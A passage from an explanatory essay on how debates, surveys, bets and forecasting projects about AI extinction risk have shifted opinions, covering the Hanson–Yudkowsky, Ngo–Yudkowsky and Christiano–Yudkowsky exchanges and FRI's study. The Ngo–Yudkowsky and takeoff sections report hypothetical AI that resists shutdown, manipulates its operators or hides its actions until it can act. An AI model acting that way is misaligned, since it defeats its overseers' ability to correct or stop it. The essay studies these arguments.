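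About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but their mean estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The median makes the change look larger than it was because respondents chose among seven ranges and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another.

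Who moved depended a good deal on how much people said they had already heard about the topic:

| Heard or read beforehand | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing. Among the relative newcomers in the first row, 60% moved up and nobody moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody moved up and two moved down. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that two people are too few to establish a trend, but the fact that no expert moved up fits the pattern in the rest of the table.

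Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard most of the arguments and taken them into account in their estimates. Similarly, one reader of Von Wendt's account of the Toronto debate thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but moved towards Bengio, mostly because the other side had said nothing new. If familiarity is the main reason, the experts' lack of movement doesn't show that they were stubborn or that the arguments were bad. The familiarity ratings are also less reliable because the survey asked for them only after the event, when someone surprised by the talk may have decided that they hadn't known much.

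The event also created a disagreement between people who knew more and people who knew less. Their estimates were similar beforehand, but afterwards those who knew less tended to give higher ones, and their confidence had risen the most. Kestin and Soares take the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign that people really were updating their beliefs. That seems right, but an hour spent mostly on one side's case could make people more confident whether or not the case was sound.

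The audience had chosen to come to a talk about a book with that title, and its views before the event were unusual. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a nearly identical question that did not mention unimpeded development. Before the event, 93% of the respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study, and they list self-selection and possible pressure to agree with the speaker among its limitations. There was no comparison group, and no later survey to show whether the newcomers still gave the higher figures a month later.

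### The case for arguing in public

Conjecture, an AI safety company where most staff expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, has a standing offer to debate AI risk in public, preferably live on YouTube or Twitch. It argues that public debates "spread truth by testing ideas and filtering out weaker arguments", and that they force people to be coherent over time or change their beliefs when new evidence appears.

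Conjecture had given further reasons when it described an earlier project, a series of written discussions in 2022. It wrote that people who discuss AI only in private tend to take inconsistent positions over time, sometimes unintentionally, whereas a public statement works as a small commitment or prediction. Readers can point out mistakes in it, and later debaters can start from a better version. Conjecture also said that organisations can't coordinate on AI unless they know what the others believe.

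Most of these benefits come from the public record, and they could be real even if the audience votes for the wrong side. Anyone can still check in 2026 what a speaker predicted on stage in 2023. The claim that debate filters out weaker arguments is more doubtful, because it depends on how well the audience can recognize them. One critic of the offer replied that public debates very rarely converge on the truth, and that speakers are under pressure to say the many things that sound good on stage but fail under careful analysis.

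The 2022 project was closer to dialectic. Two people wrote to each other for about two hours in a private channel, where possible with a moderator who helped them find their cruxes. They could edit the transcript afterwards or refuse to publish it. Even so, many people who wanted to take part had employers who would not let them share their positions publicly. One OpenAI researcher did take part, but OpenAI strongly recommended against publishing the discussion, and it never appeared. So the public record that Conjecture values has gaps, and they are probably not random, since employees of AI companies are among those who know most about unreleased systems.

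Conjecture's later offer gives priority to people with more reach or prominence. That is understandable if the aim is to inform the public, but it gives up debate's openness to critics without status, which Temple valued.

### What a change in votes measures

After the Toronto debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. The votes don't show this. Three points is the net change, and many different numbers of people could have produced it. For every 100 people in the hall, assuming that they all voted twice, these are three of the possibilities:

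| Left the "for" side | Joined the "for" side | Changed their minds | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 64–36 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 64–36 |
| 36 | 33 | 69 | 64–36 |

The third is hardly plausible, but the published totals don't rule it out. The Harvard survey avoided this problem by matching each person's two answers. Twenty-nine people moved up and six moved down, so 39% of respondents changed their answer, although the net movement was only 26%.

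The second row also shows how a side can win by luck. Suppose 9% of the people on each side are so undecided that they happen to choose the other option in the second vote. Out of every 100 voters, about six supporters and three opponents switch, so the opponents gain three points and win without persuading anyone. Random switching gives a small advantage to the side that starts out behind, because the larger side has more people to lose.

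Some ballots reduce this problem by including an undecided option. Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* reported that before an earlier debate in New York on whether to distrust the promises of AI, 30% were for the motion, 41% against and 29% undecided. But a vote for or against still doesn't show how much someone's view changed. A listener in Toronto whose estimate of the risk fell from 40% to 5% might have voted for the motion both times, while one whose estimate fell from 2% to 1% might have switched.

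Even a poll that measured changes of opinion perfectly would combine the strength of the arguments with things such as how well the speakers performed and which arguments the audience had already heard. The Harvard result shows how hard these influences are to separate. A listener who knows in advance that Soares will argue for the danger shouldn't expect, on average, to leave more worried. If someone at 50% could foresee that the talk would take them to 57%, they would have reason to say 57% before it began. One audience can still reasonably move together, because everyone in it heard the same talk and it may have been better than they expected. But if audiences nearly always move towards whoever is speaking, they are behaving like the credulous judge who forgets about the third letter. One way to test this would be to repeat the event for a similar audience with an equally able sceptic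 in Soares's place.

Kestin and Soares report likelihood ratios for their results, including 512 to 1 for the newcomers. All nine newcomers who changed their answer moved up, which would happen one time in 512 if each had been as likely to move down as up. This is strong evidence that the event tended to push newcomers upwards, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, because an equally persuasive talk for a false conclusion could have had the same effect.

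A shift in the audience's vote is evidence about AI only if audiences move towards the truth more often than away from it. Suppose that the correct side wins 60% of debates like the one in Toronto. LeCun and Mitchell's victory would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against the motion, and someone who put the danger at 20% would go down to about 14%. If the correct side wins only half the time, they would stay at 20%. Nobody knows the real figure for debates about AI risk, because nobody can yet check which side was correct, although experiments on questions with known answers can measure how often judges choose the correct side. Even a figure of 60% would matter mainly to people who had missed the debate. Those who watched it have already heard the arguments, so they learn from the vote only how other people judged them.

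## Yudkowsky's long exchanges with Hanson, Ngo and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, has taken part in some of the longest recorded arguments about AI risk. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. In late 2021 he spent weeks in a chatroom with Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and other researchers who shared many of his assumptions but thought catastrophe less likely. Unlike the debaters in Toronto, these people had time to answer each other in detail, and they made claims that readers can now check against later events.

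### Hanson and Yudkowsky on fast takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far above it. Yudkowsky thought this might take weeks or even hours, while Hanson expected it to take much longer. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI very quickly improving its own abilities. According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated the same themes live in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The 730-page book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate. Its publisher, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), added a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report in which Yudkowsky developed his case further.

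Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts. Many people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention would help people make the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Companies can buy or copy one another's improvements, so no single project would get far ahead. Hanson also expected people to learn to emulate human brains in software, and thought cheap copies of human minds would transform the labour market.

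Yudkowsky expected one system to improve itself. An AI that is good at designing AI can redesign its own program, and the new version is then better at the next redesign. Human researchers can't do this to their own brains. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether such a process would build up gradually. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny difference in how many new neutrons each neutron produces has enormous effects. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and each produces 0.999 new ones on average, about 7 are left after 5,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, there are about 148,000. By this analogy, an AI soon stalls if each improvement leads to slightly less than one further improvement, but keeps accelerating if each leads to slightly more than one.

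Hanson and Yudkowsky both described improvements that lead to more improvements. Hanson thought this would happen across the whole economy, with everyone speeding up together, while Yudkowsky thought it could happen inside one project before anyone else caught up.

Thirteen years later, Yudkowsky conceded that AI had become much more capable without improving itself. For example, OpenAI had made GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, capable largely by training a bigger model on more data. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had focused on an interesting way for AI to advance and missed a more boring one. But he didn't accept that his original argument was wrong, because he had meant it to describe what happens once AI is already very capable, not how it gets there. Ngo replied that such an argument still goes wrong if it relies on an unstated assumption that nothing else will make it less relevant.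 Yudkowsky agreed, and said that he had learned to state such assumptions.

Hanson conceded less. He returned to the subject in 2014 with a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom". Yudkowsky's own account is that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each domain, and that models like GPT-3 proved him wrong. Here is roughly how their forecasts looked by late 2026:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Late 2026 |
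|---|---|---|---|
| Will one AI design work across many domains? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, with simpler designs than Yudkowsky expected |
| Will emulated human brains transform the economy? | Yes, eventually | AI will probably come first | Nobody has emulated a human brain |
| Will one project leave the others far behind? | Very unlikely | Yes, once AI can improve itself | Not so far, and several companies remain close together |

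Yudkowsky predicted more accurately how general AI would be. Hanson's forecast about competition has been more accurate so far, but this isn't yet a fair test of Yudkowsky's, because companies haven't finished handing AI research over to AI. The question they argued about most is still open eighteen years after the exchange.

Yudkowsky also thought the debate itself had misled him. He blamed himself for paying attention to an audience that was "nodding along very seriously to Robin's arguments". He had considered how Hanson might be right and how to persuade the audience, but not how AI might advance even faster than he was claiming. He thought he might have noticed this possibility if he had faced an opponent who expected faster progress. The same difficulty arises in a persuasion game when no advocate wants to challenge a particular belief.

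### The conversations of 2021

MIRI hosted a series of discussions on the chat service Discord between September and November 2021, and published nearly unedited transcripts over the following months. Yudkowsky took part in most of them, talking first with Ngo, then with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. The series ended with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) and an open question session. Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky, the investor Jaan Tallinn and others joined in or left comments.

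Soares moderated Yudkowsky's sessions with Ngo, which each lasted about four hours, including breaks. He kept time, pointed out possible cruxes and asked each person to paraphrase the other. When Yudkowsky said that a remark of Ngo's wasn't sane, Soares warned him about attacking the person and suggested that Ngo might not mean what Yudkowsky thought. After each of the first two sessions, Ngo wrote a summary of both positions, which Yudkowsky could correct. In the first transcript, for example, Yudkowsky objected to Ngo's statement that methods for controlling AI "will not be good enough". He meant that they were far from good enough on the current course, which people could still change.

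Yudkowsky and Ngo also cleared up a confusion about the word "miracle". Yudkowsky had said people should be ready for one, and Ngo had taken the word to mean an event with negligible probability. Yudkowsky meant a favourable development that his understanding of AI didn't lead him to expect. He put the chance of one saving humanity at less than 10%, partly because people seemed so unprepared to take advantage of it. Ngo then said he was much less confident about how far they disagreed.

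### What "consequentialist" reasoning implies

Yudkowsky used "consequentialism" to mean searching through possible courses of action and picking one that leads to a preferred result. A cat catching a mouse does this imperfectly, and so does a person planning a career. In ethics, the word instead means the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right.

Yudkowsky expected that once one group could build an AI capable of destroying the world, many others would be able to do so within three months to two years. He thought someone would have to use an early AI to prevent this within that time, which he called a pivotal act. His example was building microscopic machines that melt the chips used for AI, though he said he wasn't planning to do that. He argued that a plan powerful enough to work would have to overcome all kinds of obstacles, and that an AI good at this might treat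 its operators as another obstacle if they tried to switch it off.

Soares explained this with a laser aimed at a distant target. The laser has to refocus in fog and redirect itself when it meets a mirror, but people also want it to stay scattered or redirected when they are the ones who scatter it or hold up the mirror. Yudkowsky thought such a thing wouldn't happen by default, though he didn't think it was impossible to build. He compared it to training an AI to drive red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones.

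Ngo agreed that it would be very hard to control an arbitrarily capable AI, but he hoped safer AI could help solve the problem first. Humans seek power partly because evolution rewarded it. An AI trained on mathematics or science might become better than people at research without acquiring the same drive. Ngo thought GPT-3 was some evidence for this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals of its own.

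Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without being dangerous in this way, and said that if a proof alone could save the world, he would immediately switch to working on that. AI has since become extremely good at proving theorems, but this is little evidence for Ngo over Yudkowsky, since both thought it possible. They disagreed about whether the work needed to make AI safe is enough like proving theorems for an AI to do it without becoming dangerous, and mathematical results can't settle that.

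Ngo then imagined an AI that receives a description of a hypothetical situation and writes a plan for it. This AI would reason about consequences without trying to bring anything about. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that someone could make it dangerous by describing the real world as the hypothetical situation. Ngo suggested training an AI so that it spent 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators.

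### Why Ngo and Yudkowsky got stuck

Yudkowsky repeatedly said that he didn't know how to get the central idea across. He thought people needed exercises to see consequentialism in many places, much as a child may need to count apples and then money before understanding that the order of addition doesn't matter. He hadn't worked out what those exercises were. Ngo offered to stop objecting for a while and try to learn, but this left Ngo with little to assess, because someone who can't follow an argument can't tell whether it is too deep for them or wrong.

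Ngo therefore asked for a different kind of evidence. Yudkowsky's argument drew on expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs each possible outcome by how much it wants that outcome and how likely the outcome is. Ngo thought such a deep theory should have led to surprising predictions that later came true. Yudkowsky answered that it predicts ordinary things very well, such as that people want some things more than others, and that if a new regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another. Ngo said that everybody already knew these things, and that clever people often overestimate how well a theory fits what they have already seen.

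Yudkowsky compared this to rejecting evolutionary psychology because it is already common sense that people enjoy sex. He also argued that natural selection and human beings were the only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, so anyone who claimed to set theory aside would be using an unstated theory. He added that someone lost in a forest still tries to work out which way is north.

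Soares remarked that they seemed to be going in a circle. He suspected a deeper crux about what people can conclude from a given set of observations. Yudkowsky was right that a theory can be true without making surprising predictions. But that seems to support a cautious best guess more than very high confidence in disaster, because with only two examples it's hard to tell a deep pattern from a coincidence.

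The same problem came up when they discussed politics, where they drew different conclusions about AI from the same facts about the pandemic. Yudkowsky expected governments to do little to prepare for advanced AI, and cited the US authorities' ban on hospitals using their own Covid tests. Ngo replied that governments had also imposed extremely costly lockdowns, which could suggest that they will restrict a new technology even when the risk is small. He wasn't predicting this, but he thought Yudkowsky was choosing the most pessimistic lesson.

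Soares suggested a more specific crux about AI itself. He thought GPT-3 relied on huge numbers of shallow patterns and such systems could neither save the world nor destroy it. He expected a sharp change when AI became able to make deep, coherent plans. Ngo seemed to expect a longer period in which people could study moderately capable AI and use it to make later systems safer.

The evidence since then is mixed. AI can now plan and carry out long tasks, which Soares might count as the change he expected. But this ability improved over several years and many public releases, which fits Ngo's picture better. People have had time to study such systems, though it's unclear whether they have learned enough.

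### What they thought of the format

After the third session, Ngo said he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but hadn't changed his mind much. He expected to move somewhat toward them after thinking more, though probably not most of the way. He thought live conversation was giving them diminishing returns and suggested writing longer essays. He was unsure what would resolve whatever disagreement remained.

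Yudkowsky thought the discussion had suffered because he and Ngo spent too much time on abstractions and on discussing the discussion itself. He wanted at least one session only on concrete details, and admitted that he had been surprisingly bad at staying concrete himself. He also noticed that he had come with points to make and Ngo with questions, so he often seemed to be avoiding Ngo's questions. In hindsight, he thought they both should have started by stating their positions.

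Soares was more positive, saying after the second session that the conversations had gone slightly better than he expected. Ngo described Soares's moderation as well timed and useful, and Tallinn reported learning several new things. Yudkowsky had argued that regulations would keep much useful AI off the market, whatever it could do in a laboratory. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, said this point had moved him somewhat towards expecting AI to be dangerous before people had deployed it widely.

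The conversations helped people understand one another, and writing and correcting summaries seems especially useful for that. The conversations did much less to bring the two main participants to the same view. Most of the people involved also knew each other's work and had years of background in the subject. One reader of the transcripts asked for a short summary to find out what the participants were discussing.

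### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff speed

Towards the end of their discussion, Ngo thought that much of the disagreement depended on how fast takeoff would be, and he asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be fast, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double.

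In the essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano went through together, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the economy, because its developers would be doing all they could to make it useful. Governments and researchers would then see the danger growing and have some time to respond.

Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first but did not think it would have nearly as large an effect. He noted that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees, whose brains are quite similar to ours, have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. An AI might act if it could hide everything it was doing but wait if it could hide only 95%. He also thought regulation would keep early AI from having much effect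 on growth. He mainly expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

Christiano had anticipated the comparison with chimpanzees, arguing that evolution wasn't trying to make them useful and so may have missed gradual improvements that engineers would look for. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still found a fairly small change to a brain that led to a huge range of new abilities, which shows that such changes exist. This is a good reason not to rule out a sudden jump, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find such a change before they have built many useful systems. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion, Rob Bensinger of MIRI questioned how much the history of innovation could settle. He argued that whether there is an efficient way to match human scientific reasoning is simply a fact about the physical world.

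### The search for a bet

Christiano wanted to find out whose view led to better predictions, and offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky thought the end point of AI development was easier to predict than the path to it. He said he was rarely more than 75% confident of an answer unless it was obvious.

Yudkowsky did list some things he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including average programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling in four years before the end of the world. Christiano didn't expect the salaries, and thought spending on that scale would come only after people had faced the main danger. He was willing to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could win such a bet only once the world was nearly over, when it would have been hard to collect.

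Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual six-problem contest for school students. A forecasting site put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky thought the chance was at least 16%. Christiano first suggested less than 4%, but raised his estimate after looking at past problems. In some years a contestant needs to solve only four problems for gold, and a program might get lucky if several of them suit mechanical calculation.

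Christiano set out the final terms in an early 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits and using a system built before the contest. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as normally problem 6, but problem 3 for certain combinations of topics. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for the hardest problem, and Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast for gold as exactly 16%. They staked no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit of what Christiano called "epistemic credit", meaning that a person who had trusted them equally might then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano.

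The wording left some room for dispute. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before that year's contest. Christiano discussed the difference on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Yudkowsky had also rejected the original challenge's requirement that developers publish the AI's code before the contest.

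In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Former medallists graded OpenAI's answers, and the contest's own graders marked Google DeepMind's. One reader of Christiano's post wasn't sure at first that OpenAI's announcement met the terms, but the market later resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed it, so Yudkowsky had won. Neither AI solved problem 6, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule, so Christiano's more confident forecast held.

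### How little the result settles

Both men had thought that an AI gold was unlikely. Yudkowsky gained because he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, a likelihood ratio of 2. The table shows what this means for an observer who initially thinks that they are equally likely to be the better guide:

| | Gold | No gold |
|---|---|---|
| Probability according to Christiano | 8% | 92% |
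| Probability according to Yudkowsky | 16% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour | 2 | 0.91 |
| Observer's confidence in Yudkowsky afterwards | 67% | 48% |

Even this may be too large an update. Christiano pointed out that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, and later said it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way. One reader suggested the right factor was closer to 1.05, which would move the observer from 50% to about 51%.

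We also can't learn much from the result about why Yudkowsky was right. Another reader had put the chance of gold at 30%, based only on a feeling that it would be easier than most people thought, and earned nearly twice as much credit as Yudkowsky by the same scoring. A commenter said at the time that most people working in deep learning would probably also go above 16%. Many of them didn't share Yudkowsky's views about takeoff.

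Christiano had said in advance how a gold would change his opinions. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from about 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3, and that without a gold, his probability of a fast takeoff should have fallen only to about 28%. Writing this down beforehand was good practice, because Kahneman and Treisman had found it easy to explain away a result once they had seen it.

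The way the AI won may have weakened the case for fast takeoff. Christiano had thought a gold medal would show that engineering effort mattered more than the steady growth of machine learning systems. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold with language models that wrote ordinary proofs, and OpenAI described its model as general-purpose rather than built for mathematics. This could be evidence that more computing power and better general training were enough, which is closer to Christiano's view of progress. The result is still evidence that AI was advancing faster than he expected.

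The probability of catastrophe also depends on how dangerous each kind of takeoff would be. Suppose someone shares Christiano's original 30% for a fast takeoff, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% after a fast takeoff and 20% after a slow one. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 26%. If the Olympiad result raises their probability of a fast takeoff to 50%, as Christiano said it would for him, the overall probability rises only to 30%. Two people who disagree about those conditional probabilities can agree about takeoff speed and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

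Christiano knew that the bet was a weak test. He described it as mostly a check on an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and wrote that they had been unable to find a disagreement on many better questions. They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a more surprising prediction, but found nothing clear that would be decided in time. People searching for bets also risk testing whatever is easy to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute later looked for useful questions more systematically.

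An observer would need about seven independent results as strong as this one, all pointing the same way, to move from 1% to more than 50% on any claim. After months of conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky had found one such bet. Christiano wished they had more, but he didn't expect any single bet to be decisive. In his experience, events usually undermine a person's view of the world a little at a time.

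## The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent months looking for tests on which their predictions differed, and found one weak bet. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to forecast more accurately, organized a larger search in April and May 2023. For eight weeks, 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who took the possibility seriously examined their disagreement. FRI measured how much the participants expected each proposed test to change their minds.

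### The tournament of 2022

The project followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They forecast threats to humanity and dozens of smaller developments, and tried to persuade one another.

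Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so FRI paid mostly for other things, such as persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of smaller events and correct guesses about what other participants would say, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table combines the medians for all causes, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, with those for AI, from Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 2024 report on the follow-up.

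| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups mostly agreed where they had plenty of data, for example on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about events that had never happened, and most of all about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

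Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepted that this was a real disagreement between capable people. He lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, and said he couldn't make himself go lower. But he objected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions probably wasn't enough to absorb them.

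Participants' accounts support him. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, complained that the organizers had spread the persuasion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few cruxes. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

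### Eight weeks of closer examination

For the follow-up, FRI chose 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected each to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

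The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century may be decisive, along with other material on AI risk. Most of the discussion took place on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The sceptics could question AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind, in three further sessions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

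They all forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is stricter than the Harvard survey's, which included permanent and severe disempowerment. If AI took control of the world but left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous, that would not count as an existential catastrophe here.

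| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group moved in no clear direction. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who raised theirs only to correct a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The median concerned participant's odds were about 333 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 208 times at the end.

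The discussions may have caused little of even this modest convergence. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants whose forecasts moved cited that reaction. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability to AI taking over without causing a catastrophe of this kind, and one gave no reason. The project may still have contributed, since one of the three who cited policy had also been thinking harder about regulation. FRI had no comparison group of similar people who only followed the news for two months.

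Among scholars in other adversarial collaborations who responded to Isch and colleagues, about 34% said someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and about 41% said it was complicated. These figures are hard to compare with FRI's because scholars in such projects can usually run an experiment together, whereas FRI's participants had only each other's arguments and the news.

Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. The sceptics' initial estimates ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, and by the end the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%. Very small estimates can also depend heavily on wording. In a survey of the public linked to the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An FRI employee thought the tournament's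 participants were less susceptible to this, but nobody had checked.

### Whether the two groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement: the groups had not engaged enough with each other's arguments, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different worldviews that went beyond AI.

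Alexander's objection is a version of the explanation from poor engagement. To test it, FRI asked everyone at the end to list the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's list for the other side with the other side's own list. The lists mostly matched. Both groups knew, for instance, that sceptics thought extinction would require many separate failures and that killing everyone is hard. Both also knew that concerned participants thought nobody could yet reliably make advanced AI share people's goals, and that competition would make companies careless.

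One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its opening argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also said the other side had misunderstood them. Seven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not.

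Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation in one place and strong in another. Moderate seems right. After a median of 80 hours, the sceptics were familiar with the arguments, which answers the simplest form of Alexander's objection. But someone can list an opponent's arguments accurately without seeing why the opponent finds them convincing, as Ngo had found with Yudkowsky.

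### Measuring how much a crux is worth

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, events by 2030 should bring their views closer together. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that everyone spent about ten minutes on, and set aside about an hour each for four questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about the main question if it happened. From these answers, FRI worked out what they would think if it didn't.

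Rosenberg and colleagues compared the questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the main question by finding out the answer to the crux. An event that almost certainly won't happen scores low, even if it would greatly change the person's forecast on the main question. A likely event also scores low if it wouldn't change that forecast.

In one of their examples, a concerned participant puts catastrophe at 25% and considers a crux that has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. These figures have to average out to the starting estimate:

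0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Since the average change in the estimate is always zero, value of information measures the average reduction in uncertainty instead. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the standard measure of uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This gives 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. For the participant in the example it gives:

| | Chance | Estimate of catastrophe | Uncertainty in bits |
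|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 25% | 0.811 |
| The crux happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.335 |
| The crux doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.878 |

value of information = 0.811 − (0.20 × 0.335 + 0.80 × 0.878) = 0.042

An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811 bits of uncertainty, so this crux is worth about 5% as much as the oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues use a different unit, which doesn't affect the percentage. The most likely result, that the crux doesn't happen, leaves the participant a little more uncertain than before.

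This is about how much the best question was worth to the median concerned participant when each person could choose their own. For the median sceptic, the figure was nearly 10%. When everyone in a group had to use the same question, the best one was worth about 2.4% of an oracle to the median concerned participant and 1.2% to the median sceptic.

The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

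### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

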